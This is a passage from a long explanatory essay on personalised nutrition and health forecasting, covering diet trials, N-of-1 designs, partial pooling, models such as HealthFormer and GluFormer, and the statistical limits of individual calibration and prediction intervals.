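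A trial average shows that the diet caused the change, which overcomes the main weakness of an association. An assistant can use it to say what happens on average to people like those in the trial. For someone who has never tried the diet, that average is often the best single estimate available.

A subgroup result is still an average, but of a narrower group. It helps only if the subgroup really responds differently, and many plausible subgroups do not. According to Marino and colleagues, the DIETFITS trial assigned 609 adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet. Neither insulin secretion nor a genotype that researchers had chosen in advance predicted which diet would lead a participant to lose more weight. Later analyses of three other trials suggested that fasting glucose and insulin might help match people to diets differing in fibre and whole grains, but researchers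 ran those analyses after the trials had ended, when it is easier to find a pattern by chance.

In a crossover trial, each person tries both options, but if they try each only once, researchers can't tell a personal response from a good week. Repeating the comparison helps separate the two. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* used this design for blood pressure. Each patient took all four of the usual first-choice drugs, one at a time and without knowing which was which, and then repeated two of them. If a patient did better on the same drug both times, the season or an ordinary fluctuation is a less likely explanation. Such a trial shows how much people's responses differ, which a parallel trial can only estimate by subtraction, and it gives some information about each participant.

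An N-of-1 trial compares two options enough times to draw conclusions about one person, who alternates between them in random order, ideally without knowing which one she is on. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, explain that the condition must be long-term and the effects reversible, or the comparison will be misleading. Effects can also carry over into the next period, so one trial of nicotine gum for ulcerative colitis took measurements only in the later part of each two-week period. Diets are hard to disguise, which matters more when measuring hunger or energy than when measuring LDL.

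Time is the main obstacle. Someone with a glucose sensor can compare two breakfasts in a few weeks. But if measuring the effect on LDL requires four weeks on each diet, eight comparisons of two diets take 64 weeks.

### Partial pooling

Most people will have much less personal data than that, perhaps one or two attempts at a diet. An assistant should consider these results without taking them at face value. One way to do this is partial pooling, which combines a person's own results with the population average and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

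Araujo and colleagues explain it by two extremes. If a patient has never tried either treatment, the estimate should come entirely from other people. If she has compared them over an extremely long series, other people's results hardly matter. In between, a weighted average of the two may do better than either. Suppose that individual responses in the population have a standard deviation of *τ*, that one comparison in one person has an error of *σ*, and that she has made *k* comparisons. Then:

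weight on her own results = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*k*)

In the LDL example, *τ* is 6, *σ* is 17 and the population average is −10. Suppose the woman tries the diet once and her LDL falls by 24. Her result gets a weight of 36/(36 + 289), or 11%, so the best estimate of her response is a fall of about 12. If she averages −24 over four comparisons, the weight rises to 33% and the estimate to a fall of 15. With the same average over eight comparisons, her results and the population average get equal weight, and the estimate is a fall of 17.

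The dispute about responders is therefore about the size of *τ*. If everyone responds identically, *τ* is zero and her own results should never move the estimate from −10. If *τ* is 15, a single fall of 24 gets a weight of 44% and moves the estimate to −16. An assistant can't sensibly decide how much weight to give one person's results without estimating how much people differ.

The formula also supports Senn's counterintuitive point that, for measurements such as cholesterol, the average of all participants can give a more accurate prediction for a person than that person's own data taken just once. Here, a single trial of the diet measures the woman's response with a typical error of 17, while the population average is typically off by only 6.

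People's usual LDL levels differ far more than their responses to a diet do. By the figures in the previous section, one blood test should get a weight of 88% in estimating a person's usual level. So an assistant can reasonably rely on her own tests to estimate her current LDL and still rely mostly on trials to estimate how a diet will change it.

Partial pooling reduces the typical error across all users, but it can increase the error for people whose true response is unusual. If the woman's true response is a fall of 30, the assistant will underestimate it until she has repeated the comparison many times.

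### Whether personalised diets beat good advice

Since few people will run a year-long experiment on themselves, some apps try to predict individual responses from other measurements. The best-known model, by Zeevi and colleagues in 2015, used blood tests, questionnaires, body measurements and gut bacteria to predict how far a meal would raise a person's glucose. *Effect of a Personalized Diet to Reduce Postprandial Glycemic Response* (Popp, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Zeevi's team trained the model on 800 people and found similar accuracy in 100 others. But accurate predictions don't establish that following them improves anyone's health. Marino and colleagues point out that a tailored diet has to outperform good general advice rather than a placebo.

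The most favourable comparison comes from *Personalized Postprandial Glucose Response–Targeting Diet Versus Mediterranean Diet for Glycemic Control* (Ben-Yacov, Godneva and colleagues, 2021). The trial assigned 225 adults with prediabetes to six months on either a Mediterranean diet or a diet designed by an algorithm to keep their predicted glucose responses low. The algorithm's diet reduced HbA1c and daily time with glucose above 140 mg/dL significantly more than the Mediterranean diet did. The groups did not differ significantly on a glucose tolerance test, in which everyone takes the same drink.

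That result may come from eating less carbohydrate, which lowers glucose in nearly everyone, rather than from personal prediction. Bermingham, Linenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health*, note that most people on the algorithm's diet ate less carbohydrate, and more protein and fat, than those on the Mediterranean diet. To isolate the value of the predictions, a trial would need a control group that cut carbohydrate by the same amount without them.

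In a smaller crossover pilot, *Effects of personalized diets by prediction of glycemic responses on glycemic control*, people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes spent two weeks on each kind of diet. The personalised diet lowered average glucose responses and reduced fluctuations. The paper also reports that every participant did better on it by at least one glucose measure, but this doesn't show that everyone benefited, because each person tried each diet only once and could have scored better on one measure by chance. If the two diets were equally good and a person had five independent measures, the chance of a better score on at least one would be 97%. Real glucose measures overlap, so the actual chance would be lower.

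Popp and colleagues tested Zeevi's model against a low-fat diet for weight loss. They randomised 204 adults with overweight or obesity who also had prediabetes or moderately controlled type 2 diabetes. Both groups had the same calorie target and 14 counselling sessions, but the personalised group also saw meals scored green, yellow or red for their predicted glucose response. After six months, the personalised group had lost 3.3% of their weight and the low-fat group 4.3%, a difference that was not significant (95% interval from 0.4 points in favour of the personalised diet to 2.5 points against it). About a quarter of participants did not complete the six-month assessment. The personalised diet was designed to reduce swings in blood glucose, and it might still have improved glucose levels.

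Bermingham and colleagues tested a broader program in the ZOE METHOD trial. The program scored foods for each person using their glucose and triglyceride responses, gut bacteria and health history, and delivered the scores through an app with general lessons on diet. The researchers, some of whom worked for ZOE, randomly assigned 347 adults, 86% of them women, to 18 weeks of either the program or standard US dietary guidelines.

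Of the trial's two main outcomes, triglycerides fell by 0.13 mmol/L (about 12 mg/dL) more in the personalised group, but LDL did not differ significantly. The estimated LDL difference was 0.04 mmol/L (under 2 mg/dL), with an interval that excludes an average benefit much above 6 mg/dL. The personalised group also lost 2.5 kg more weight. An assistant can quote the average fall in triglycerides, which is about 10% of the starting level, but it is far below the reference change value, so most users couldn't confirm it from their own results.

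The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. The control group received a leaflet, a short video, online resources and check-ins, and the researchers deliberately did not match the two groups for contact or intensity. Regular attention and an app that scores foods could produce weight loss even if the scores were the same for everyone. LDL did fall by 0.20 mmol/L in the 35 people, a third of the personalised group, who followed the program most closely, but they chose to do so and may have differed from the others in many ways.

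Trials that compare levels of personalisation are more informative on this point, and their results have been discouraging. In Food4Me, a European trial of 1,607 adults described by Marino and colleagues, personalised advice improved diet quality more than general advice did. But advice that also used body measurements, blood tests and genes did no better than advice based only on what people already ate. *Planetary Health Diet-Compatible Food Substitutions in Obesity* describes a similar result from PREVENTOMICS, in which recommendations based on detailed molecular tests did not improve general dietary habits or health compared with the control group.

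The newest trial with results, PreVa, is more encouraging. Marino and colleagues report that it randomised 80 adults with overweight or mild obesity to individual menu plans through an app, printed plans with counselling, plans alone, or general recommendations. After 12 weeks, the app group had lost 6.5% of their weight, the counselling group 7.3%, the group with plans alone 6.0%, and the group with general recommendations 2.1%. With about 20 people per group, the trial could easily have missed differences between the three ways of delivering a plan. It also had no group given equally detailed standard menus, so the benefit may come from having a menu at all. *A Real-Life Digital Intervention for Personalized Nutrition in Adults* (de Jong, Hoevenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes another randomised trial, run mainly to find out whether researchers could conduct one entirely remotely.

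None of these trials repeated both diets in the same people, so even the successful ones don't show which participants would have done just as well on the general advice.

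## What current models can forecast about one person

A diet trial gives an average, but a forecast for one person needs a model that starts from that person's own measurements. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a model from April 2026 that covers an unusually wide range of measurements. The researchers trained it on data from the Human Phenotype Project, which has examined about 15,000 people in great detail and re-examined some of them about two years later.

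### From measurements to a forecast

HealthFormer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants. A chat assistant processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. HealthFormer does the same with measurements. The researchers divided each biomarker's training values into bins with roughly equal numbers of readings, each with its own token. LDL has 17 bins, and a reading of 128 might become the token for "LDL between 126 and 130". The model also receives the exact value, the date, and the person's age and sex. It covers 667 kinds of measurement, including blood tests, body scans, sleep, food logs and medicines. A person's history is a sequence of up to 25,000 tokens in chronological order.

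A user names a biomarker and a future date, and the model outputs a probability for each bin, or range of values, of that biomarker. The point forecast is the average of the bins' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. An assistant could also add up the probabilities of the bins above 140 to get the chance of exceeding 140, or cut off the lowest and highest 10% of the distribution to get an 80% interval.

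The bins lose detail at the extremes, though. The top LDL bin holds the highest 6% of readings. In the earlier hypothetical population, with an average of 120 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30, it would start at about 167, so future LDLs of 170 and 220 would fall in the same bin.

To simulate a drug, the researchers add tokens for it to the person's record, ten a month for a daily medicine, and repeat the query. The simulated effect is the difference between the forecasts with and without those tokens. In the paper's illustration, the LDL forecast for a patient with an LDL of 160 is 175 without treatment and 110 with a statin. No token stands for a diet, so the researchers edit the person's food log instead. To simulate a 20% cut in calories, they multiply the recorded energy, fat and sugar by 0.8.

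### Two-year forecasts and a four-input formula

Lutsker and colleagues tested two-year forecasts on 1,364 people whose data they had kept out of training. They gave the model everything from each person's first visit and used it to predict the measurements at the second. The average correlation (*r*) between forecast and result ranged from 0.25 for ultrasound measurements to 0.65 for body measurements such as weight and waist.

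A correlation of 0.65 can overstate a model's forecasting skill because it compares people with each other. A man who weighs 100 kg today will probably still be among the heavier participants in two years, so forecasts based only on participants' current weights can correlate well with the results.

The methods section compares HealthFormer with two simple forecasters. One repeats the first reading, and its correlations were on average 0.0235 lower than HealthFormer's. The other is a linear regression on the first reading, age, sex and body mass index (BMI), and its correlations were on average 0.0010 lower. So a formula with four inputs did about as well, on average, as a model with 139 million parameters and hundreds of kinds of data. The main text instead emphasises that HealthFormer won 51 of the 57 comparisons in which the difference was significant. That is a real advantage for some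 measurements, but the difference was not significant for most of the 338 that HealthFormer forecast.

Correlation is also unaffected by some errors that matter to a user. A forecaster whose LDL predictions are all 20 mg/dL too high has the same correlation as one without that error.

In data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, HealthFormer's summary of a person's measurements ranked people by risk better than age, sex and BMI did for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death. It also beat established risk scores wherever they were available. In a tougher comparison in the supplement, a standard statistical model fitted directly to the ordinary measurements did better than HealthFormer on 17 of the 30, though often by a tiny margin.

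### Six-month changes, translated for one person

Someone starting a diet wants to know how much a measurement will change, which is harder to forecast than its level. Lutsker and colleagues tested HealthFormer's forecasts of this change on 200 participants in the Ben-Yacov trial, which compared an algorithm-based diet with a Mediterranean one. HealthFormer had not been trained on data from these people, although the same research group ran the trial and used the same type of sensor and food log.

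The correlations below are between predicted and measured changes over six months. The last column is √(1 − *r*²), the share of the original spread that remains after someone has seen the forecast.

| Measurement | People | *r* | Spread remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diastolic blood pressure | 194 | 0.78 | 63% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 194 | 0.69 | 72% |
| BMI | 200 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Fasting glucose | 200 | 0.61 | 79% |
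| HbA1c | 200 | 0.49 | 87% |
| LDL cholesterol | 13 | 0.62 | 79% |

In a straight-line relationship, a forecast with correlation *r* can account for at most a share *r*² of the variance, so the standard deviation of what remains is at least √(1 − *r*²) times the original. Suppose that changes in fasting glucose have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL across the participants. Without a forecast, the 80% range for one person's change is about 13 mg/dL either side of the average. With a forecast at *r* = 0.61, it is about 10 mg/dL either side of the predicted change. If the average change is near zero and the changes follow a bell curve, this forecast gets the direction right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

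The LDL result comes from only 13 people. Its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.87, so the forecast might remove half of the spread or almost none. The highest correlation in the trial, 0.89 for triglycerides, also comes from 13 people, so an assistant shouldn't present either figure as established accuracy.

These forecasts also used information that a person choosing a diet doesn't have. HealthFormer received six months of glucose readings and food logs, plus any measurements from clinic visits during the trial. HbA1c reflects recent glucose, so the sensor readings already contained much of the information needed to predict it. For the six measurements with at least 190 participants, the average correlation was 0.64 with all this information and 0.39 with baseline data alone. The lower figure, which leaves 92% of the spread, is more relevant to someone who hasn't started the diet yet.

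### What the first reading alone could predict

Even 0.39 needs a comparison. Because of regression to the mean, a forecaster can predict changes while knowing nothing about diets. Suppose that first and second readings have the same variance *σ*² across people and a correlation of *ρ* with each other. If the change is the second reading minus the first, then:

covariance of first reading and change = *ρσ*² − *σ*² = −(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²

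variance of change = 2(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of −√((1 − *ρ*)/2). The correlation is negative because of regression to the mean, so a forecaster who predicts only this regression will achieve a positive correlation of √((1 − *ρ*)/2) with the actual changes. That is 0.22 if *ρ* is 0.9, 0.39 if it is 0.7, and 0.50 if it is 0.5. Noisier measurements make the changes easier to "predict" in this way.

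This calculation, which Lutsker and colleagues did not make, shows that a correlation of 0.39 can arise without any knowledge of how people respond to food. It doesn't show how HealthFormer makes its forecasts. The match with HealthFormer's 0.39 is partly a coincidence, since 0.7 is an illustrative value and the real one differs between biomarkers.

The later clinic visits could similarly explain much of the rise to 0.64. Suppose each person's readings scatter around a fixed personal level, with *ρ* still at 0.7. One interim reading of the same biomarker then raises the achievable correlation from 0.39 to 0.54, and two raise it to 0.60, again without any information about the diet.

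Lutsker and colleagues compared HealthFormer's forecasts of six-month changes only with a guess of no change for everyone. HealthFormer made smaller errors on 9 of the 10 biomarkers, but a forecaster that allows for regression to the mean would tend to beat that guess too. A regression on the baseline reading, like the one they used for the two-year forecasts, would have been a fairer test, ideally with the interim readings added.

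Neither the paper nor its supplement reports coverage. The researchers reduced each distribution to a point forecast before testing it, so their results don't show how often the measured value fell inside an 80% interval. The 95% intervals they give for some predicted effects describe the average of a simulated group, not the range for one person. An assistant could easily calculate an 80% interval from HealthFormer's output, but it would have no evidence that the interval contained 80% of results.

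### Simulated trials of drugs and exercise

Lutsker and colleagues also compared HealthFormer with 41 published results, mostly from randomised trials. For each result, they invented 200 participants whose age, BMI and biomarkers matched the trial's averages, simulated the treatment, and averaged the predicted effects. The average effect was in the right direction in all 41 cases and fell within the published 95% interval in 30. Getting the direction right is fairly easy for treatments known to work, so the sizes are more informative.

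| Treatment and outcome | Predicted change | Published change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL | 18.1% | 18.6% (17.5 to 19.7) |
| Amlodipine, systolic pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% (6.5 to 8.5) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL | 24.7% | 46% (43 to 49) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL | 25.1% | 37% (35.5 to 38.5) |
| High-dose semaglutide, weight | 8.3% | 14.9% (13.8 to 16.0) |
| Semaglutide, HbA1c | 11.4% | 19.3% (16.9 to 21.6) |
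| Ramipril, systolic pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5 to 3.3) |

The errors for strong statins and semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, are large enough to affect decisions. For someone with an LDL of 160, the prediction for rosuvastatin, a strong statin, implies a fall to about 120, whereas the trial result implies about 86. A patient who saw the predicted figure might decide the drug wasn't worth taking.

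Lutsker and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the training data. Few people in a general-population study change as much as people in a trial of a powerful drug, so the predictions shrink towards the smaller changes common in the data. The statin tokens also don't distinguish moderate-intensity from high-intensity treatment, and few participants took the newest drugs. More detailed tokens and more data on those drugs could reduce the errors.

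Even perfect agreement with all 41 results would confirm only the model's averages, not its forecasts of individual responses. The comparisons also included no diets, because the researchers selected only treatments with a medication or exercise token.

### When a prediction is not an effect

HealthFormer was trained on observational data, not randomised trials. The difference between two of its forecasts is therefore only an association, not the effect *Y*(diet) − *Y*(usual) described in the first section.

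Suppose a woman's food log is edited to show 20% less food, while her weight, waist and blood tests stay the same. The people in the training data who resemble this edited record may be less active than she is, or may forget to log their snacks. They are not necessarily people who used to eat like her and then cut down by 20%.

Some evidence suggests that HealthFormer has learned specific links between drugs and biomarkers. Adding a statin to the record lowered predicted LDL but left haemoglobin and sleep unchanged. Adding iron raised predicted haemoglobin but not uric acid, while the gout drug allopurinol lowered predicted uric acid without affecting haemoglobin. The model also ranked five cholesterol treatments by strength with only one pair reversed. These checks make it unlikely that the model treats any drug as a sign that health will improve. But its predictions could still reflect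 subtler differences between people who take a drug and people who don't, which Lutsker and colleagues suggest may be why it exaggerated the effects of some diabetes drugs on blood pressure and weight.

The model's developers write that they "do not present it as a counterfactual or causal engine". They think it can help rank people who receive the same treatment by their likely outcome. It can't establish which of two treatments would work better for one person. That would require data on people who had tried several comparable treatments, and such data are much harder to collect.

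An assistant that uses such a model could therefore tell the woman, "People with results like yours who eat this way have an LDL of about 118 on average." It could not subtract that from her usual forecast of 128 and tell her, "This diet will lower your LDL by 10." To state an effect, the assistant should use a figure from a randomised trial of the diet and describe it as an average. If no such trial exists, it should say the effect is unknown.

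The distinction matters even more when software uses predictions to choose a meal. *From Prediction to Intervention* (Huang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that adjusts the portions in a person's meal and then, if necessary, swaps ingredients. A separate model, fitted to that person, predicts the glucose response to each version, and the agent uses these predictions to propose better versions. In one dataset, this reduced the predicted two-hour glucose response by 16%. The study used existing public datasets, so the participants had not eaten the altered meals.

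Choosing the option with the best predicted score also favours options whose prediction errors make them look better than they are. Suppose ten versions of a dinner would all raise someone's glucose equally, and the predictor's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. The version with the lowest predicted rise will look, on average, about 15 mg/dL better than it is. If an app shows the user this prediction, her glucose will usually rise more than predicted, even if the app's predictions are accurate on average across all meals.

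### Glucose over hours, weeks and years

Glucose sensors supply far more data than occasional blood tests, so researchers have built many models for glucose alone. *MetaboNet-Bench*, a set of standard tests for people with type 1 diabetes, cites two earlier models with typical errors of 15 to 16 mg/dL when forecasting one hour ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 80% interval extends about 20 mg/dL above and below the forecast.

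Predicting the response to a meal is harder. *GlucoFM* (Li, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of daily glucose patterns built by Google researchers. They tested it on 874 meals eaten by 34 people who wore two brands of sensor. For each meal, the model received the previous day's readings, the meal's nutrients, and the person's fasting glucose, BMI and diabetes status. Its predictions were off by an average of 21.9 mg/dL over the next two hours and 25.4 mg/dL for the peak rise. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval for the peak rise would extend about 41 mg/dL above and below the prediction.

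In the same tests, most of the improvement came from the last hour of glucose readings and the meal's nutrients. Without either, the average error along the glucose curve was 26.6 mg/dL. Adding the readings reduced it to 24.5, and adding the nutrients reduced it further to 22.9. All the other information about the person combined reduced it by only one more mg/dL.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. The model's error was about 14 mg/dL, expressed as an average rise over two hours. When people on the NIH ward repeated meals, their responses varied enough that even a forecaster who knew each person's usual response to each meal would have been off by about 8 mg/dL on average. The comparison is rough because nobody on the ward had diabetes and some of Google's participants did.

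Forecasts of weekly averages suit a different purpose, such as helping a clinic decide whom to call. In *Personalized Forecasting of Glycemic Control in Type 1 and 2 Diabetes*, Cichosz, Hangaard and colleagues (2026) used one week of sensor data to forecast the next week in people with either type. For most measures, including the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the average error in type 1 diabetes was 8.5% to 16.5% of the true value. For someone who spends 70% of the week in that range, a 10% error is seven percentage points.

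Time spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL was much less predictable, with average errors of 48% in type 1 diabetes and 78% in type 2. Most people spend little time below that level, so even a small error is a large percentage of the total. Still, low glucose can be dangerous, so a reassuring forecast deserves particular caution.

Four machine-learning methods performed about equally well on these weekly forecasts, and all beat a forecast that repeated the previous week's value. Correlations for that simple forecast were between 0 and 0.38, which is surprisingly low for weekly averages of the same person. The reason is worth checking before crediting the more complex methods with the whole improvement.

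GluFormer, an earlier model from the team behind HealthFormer, forecasts much further ahead. The team trained it on more than 10 million glucose readings from 10,812 people, according to the conference paper *GluFormer* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues). *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026), the full account in Nature, reports that a version with dietary data also predicted individual glucose responses to food. The announcement from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi where some of the researchers work, highlights predictions of diabetes and cardiovascular death up to 12 years ahead (*AI foundation model GluFormer outperforms clinical standards in forecasting diabetes*, 2026). These predictions are risks, so they can help in deciding whom to screen even though they don't indicate what anyone's next glucose reading will be.

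### Language models asked for a forecast

A chat assistant can also attempt a forecast without a dedicated forecasting model. For example, in *LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment in Type 2 Diabetes with Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the prompt contains the person's demographic details and six hours of glucose readings, sometimes with three solved examples, and the language model writes its forecast as text.

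Prompting a general-purpose language model has so far done worse than training a model for the task. *It's All in the Way You Say It* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with models trained to predict high and low glucose after meals. Adapting a language model to process glucose readings directly, instead of as text in a prompt, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The adapted model's advantage over ordinary prompting was clearest for low glucose.

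General models trained on many kinds of numerical data have a similar problem. *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026) tested such models on forecasting glucose up to two hours ahead, without extra training on the task. They did not consistently beat simpler methods, including a form of linear regression. Given a day of past readings from people with type 1 diabetes, the weakest had errors 7% to 10% larger than the simpler methods at 30 minutes ahead. Larger models came closer to the simpler methods' accuracy.

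None of these tests included forecasting an LDL or blood pressure reading months ahead, where the assistant may have only two or three old results to work from. The comparison with HealthFormer suggests that a chat assistant able to run code could make these forecasts with a small regression fitted to real follow-up data. The assistant would then also have a record of the regression's past errors.

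## What calibration can and cannot promise one person

A record of past errors can show that 80% of readings fell within an assistant's 80% ranges overall. But someone looking at her own range wants to know whether the 80% applies to her, and the record can't show that, because ranges that are too narrow for some people and too wide for others can still contain 80% of all readings.

### One person in many groups

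Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) illustrates it with an insurer that wants to know the probability that a woman named Alice will die within a year. The insurer can count deaths among people like Alice, but it has to decide whether "like Alice" refers to her age, blood pressure, weight, job or vaccination history. Each choice will generally give a different probability, and matching people on all of these characteristics leaves too few to count.

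The woman from the earlier examples has the same problem. Her assistant put her risk of a heart attack within ten years at 8%, and these invented data show where that figure might come from:

| Group she belongs to | People | Heart attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her age and sex | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| ...with a family history of heart disease | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| ...who exercise regularly | 500 | 20 | 4% |
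| ...with both | 60 | 5 | 8% |

An assistant that knew only her age and sex would put her risk of a heart attack at 8%. If it also asked about family history, it would say 16%, and if it asked about exercise instead, it would say 4%. All three answers are calibrated, because heart attacks occur at the stated rate among the people who receive each one. The bottom row uses the most information about her, but it is based on five heart attacks among 60 people, which is compatible with a risk from about 3% to 18%.

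Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one gives tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. They add that a forecaster who always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help tell rainy days from dry ones.

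Researchers disagree about whether a correct probability for one person exists. Roth and colleagues leave the question open, and their mathematics allows for a world without chance, where every true probability is 0 or 1. Doctors who build risk models tend to be blunter, and one group of them has measured how much a single patient's figure depends on choices the patient never sees.

### 59,400 models and 100 patients

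Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, write that truly individual risks do not exist. Their models estimate whether a suspicious ovarian tumour is malignant, which is a diagnosis rather than a forecast. They had data on 1,122 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 of them as test patients. They used the remaining records to generate a large synthetic dataset, so that they could train models on more cases than the hospital had.

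Their preferred model was a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, with six inputs such as age and tumour size. They then varied it in ways that other competent researchers might have chosen. They used 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining measurements and filling in missing values, and training data from 3 hospitals (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), for a total of 594 combinations. For each of three training sample sizes, they trained every combination on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models per size.

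Each test patient therefore received 59,400 estimates of her risk at each sample size. The 95% range below is the width of the middle 95% of those estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the 100 patients. A 10% risk is a common threshold for recommending specialist surgery, and the bottom two rows show how often a model's estimate fell on the opposite side of it from the majority.

| | 400 training cases | 2,000 | 10,000 |
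|---|---|---|---|
| 95% range, sampling alone | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 95% range, all sources | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Minority decisions, sampling alone | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Minority decisions, all sources | 12% | 11% | 11% |

"Sampling alone" refers to the variation in estimates when the preferred model is trained on different random samples from one hospital. More data nearly eliminated this variation but did little to reduce the variation from differences in modelling, measurement and hospital. For one patient, the estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

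Discrimination, the usual measure of a model's quality, did not reveal this. It is the chance that the model estimates a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient with cancer than for a randomly chosen patient without it. It averaged 0.92 to 0.93 at every sample size, whether or not the researchers varied the modelling, measurement and hospital.

That average includes some weak models. With 10,000 training cases, discrimination ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, some models were badly calibrated, and some were useless for deciding on surgery. Part of the 0.39 therefore comes from models that a careful hospital would reject after testing them on its own patients. Cancer was also common in this group (37%), which leaves more room for estimates to differ than a rare disease would.

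However, every model used the same six inputs, so the 0.39 does not reflect the effect of choosing different characteristics, which is the reference class problem. Barreñada and colleagues think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty.

Barreñada and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of such models. They argue that a hospital has sufficient reason to use a model if it leads to better outcomes across all patients than the alternative, even though an equally useful model would sometimes recommend the opposite for the same patient. This convincingly justifies a policy of referring patients whose estimate exceeds 10%, but not telling one of them that 23% is her personal risk. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that predictions should inform decisions, not dictate them.

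We do not know how much forecasts of LDL or glucose would vary in a similar exercise. A developer could find out by refitting its model in several reasonable ways and comparing each user's forecasts.

### An interval around a risk

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) argues that models should report the uncertainty of every risk they estimate, but few do. One exception is CRASH, a calculator for brain injuries, which gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. Both ends of that interval are high, so the uncertainty may not change anyone's decision.

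Riley and colleagues trained a model on 40,830 patients to predict death after a heart attack, then trained it again on only 500. The second version gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Without the interval, a doctor could not tell that the 24% was too uncertain to be of much use.

Accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate. In one example, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but the average over all the values compatible with the data is 4.7%, which points to no biopsy.

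Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient by default how uncertain their prediction is, although members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know. Saying that 30 in 100 similar people will die within five years already leaves open which 30, and a range around the 30 is harder to understand.

Their main methods estimate how much the answer would change with a different sample of patients. In the ovarian study, this accounted for only 0.04 out of 0.39 with 10,000 training cases. An assistant that reported only this kind of interval would make its prediction look very certain, even though the choice of model mattered far more.

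Testing the model on new patients can reveal some of what such an interval misses. Riley and colleagues report that among women whom one model gave a 20% risk of breast cancer recurrence, the actual rate was probably between 25% and 45%. This corrects the estimate for the group as a whole, but women with the same estimate can differ in other ways.

### What no method can guarantee

Two mathematical results, one about calibration and one about coverage, explain why better engineering won't fully close the gap between what can be guaranteed for groups and what can be guaranteed for individuals. Both results depend on conditions that are easy to omit from a summary.

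Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, consider forecasts of a quantity such as LDL. A forecaster is individually calibrated if, for people with exactly one person's characteristics, readings fall below the forecast's middle value half the time, below its 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. Their theorem assumes:

- a finite set of data on people drawn independently from one population;
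- characteristics so detailed that no exact combination has a positive probability of recurring;
- a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same information.

Under these conditions, no test can reliably confirm that the forecaster is individually calibrated.

If no two people in the data share the same exact characteristics, and each has only one LDL reading, no test on that data can establish that a forecaster's 80% range is right for a particular person. Imagine a world where each person's LDL varies by chance, exactly as the forecaster states, and another where each person's exact characteristics completely determine her LDL, in a pattern too intricate for anyone to see. Data from the two worlds would look the same, so any test would approve the forecaster equally often in both. But in the second world, a range either certainly contains a person's reading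 or certainly misses it, so the stated 80% is wrong for everyone.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Zhao and colleagues measure it as the average gap between stated and actual probabilities across all percentiles. If a person's reading is certain to fall at percentile *u* of her forecast, written as a fraction, then:

error = (*u*² + (1 − *u*)²) / 2

This is smallest at *u* = ½, where it equals ¼. The theorem has the same limit, because a forecaster that passes the test could still have an error of at least ¼ for practically everyone.

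Zhao and colleagues propose making the forecasts partly random, because a randomised forecaster can pass a test that does imply individual calibration. But when the outcome is noisy, as LDL is, the forecasts have to become much less sharp. A user who asked twice would also get two different ranges, so randomising is hard to recommend after the heart grades that ran from F to B.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a prediction interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as "by 10–15mmHg". Even if the intervals are right for 95% of patients overall, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

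If exact combinations of characteristics don't recur, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for every individual from a finite sample, whatever the pattern in the data, must produce ranges of infinite average width. Barber and colleagues cite proofs of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. A patient could learn nothing useful about their future LDL from ranges that wide.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold in every possible group containing at least a share *δ* of the population. If the permitted miss rate is *α*, one crude solution is to lower the overall miss rate to *αδ*. Even if all the misses fell within one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most *α*. They proved that no method can do much better.

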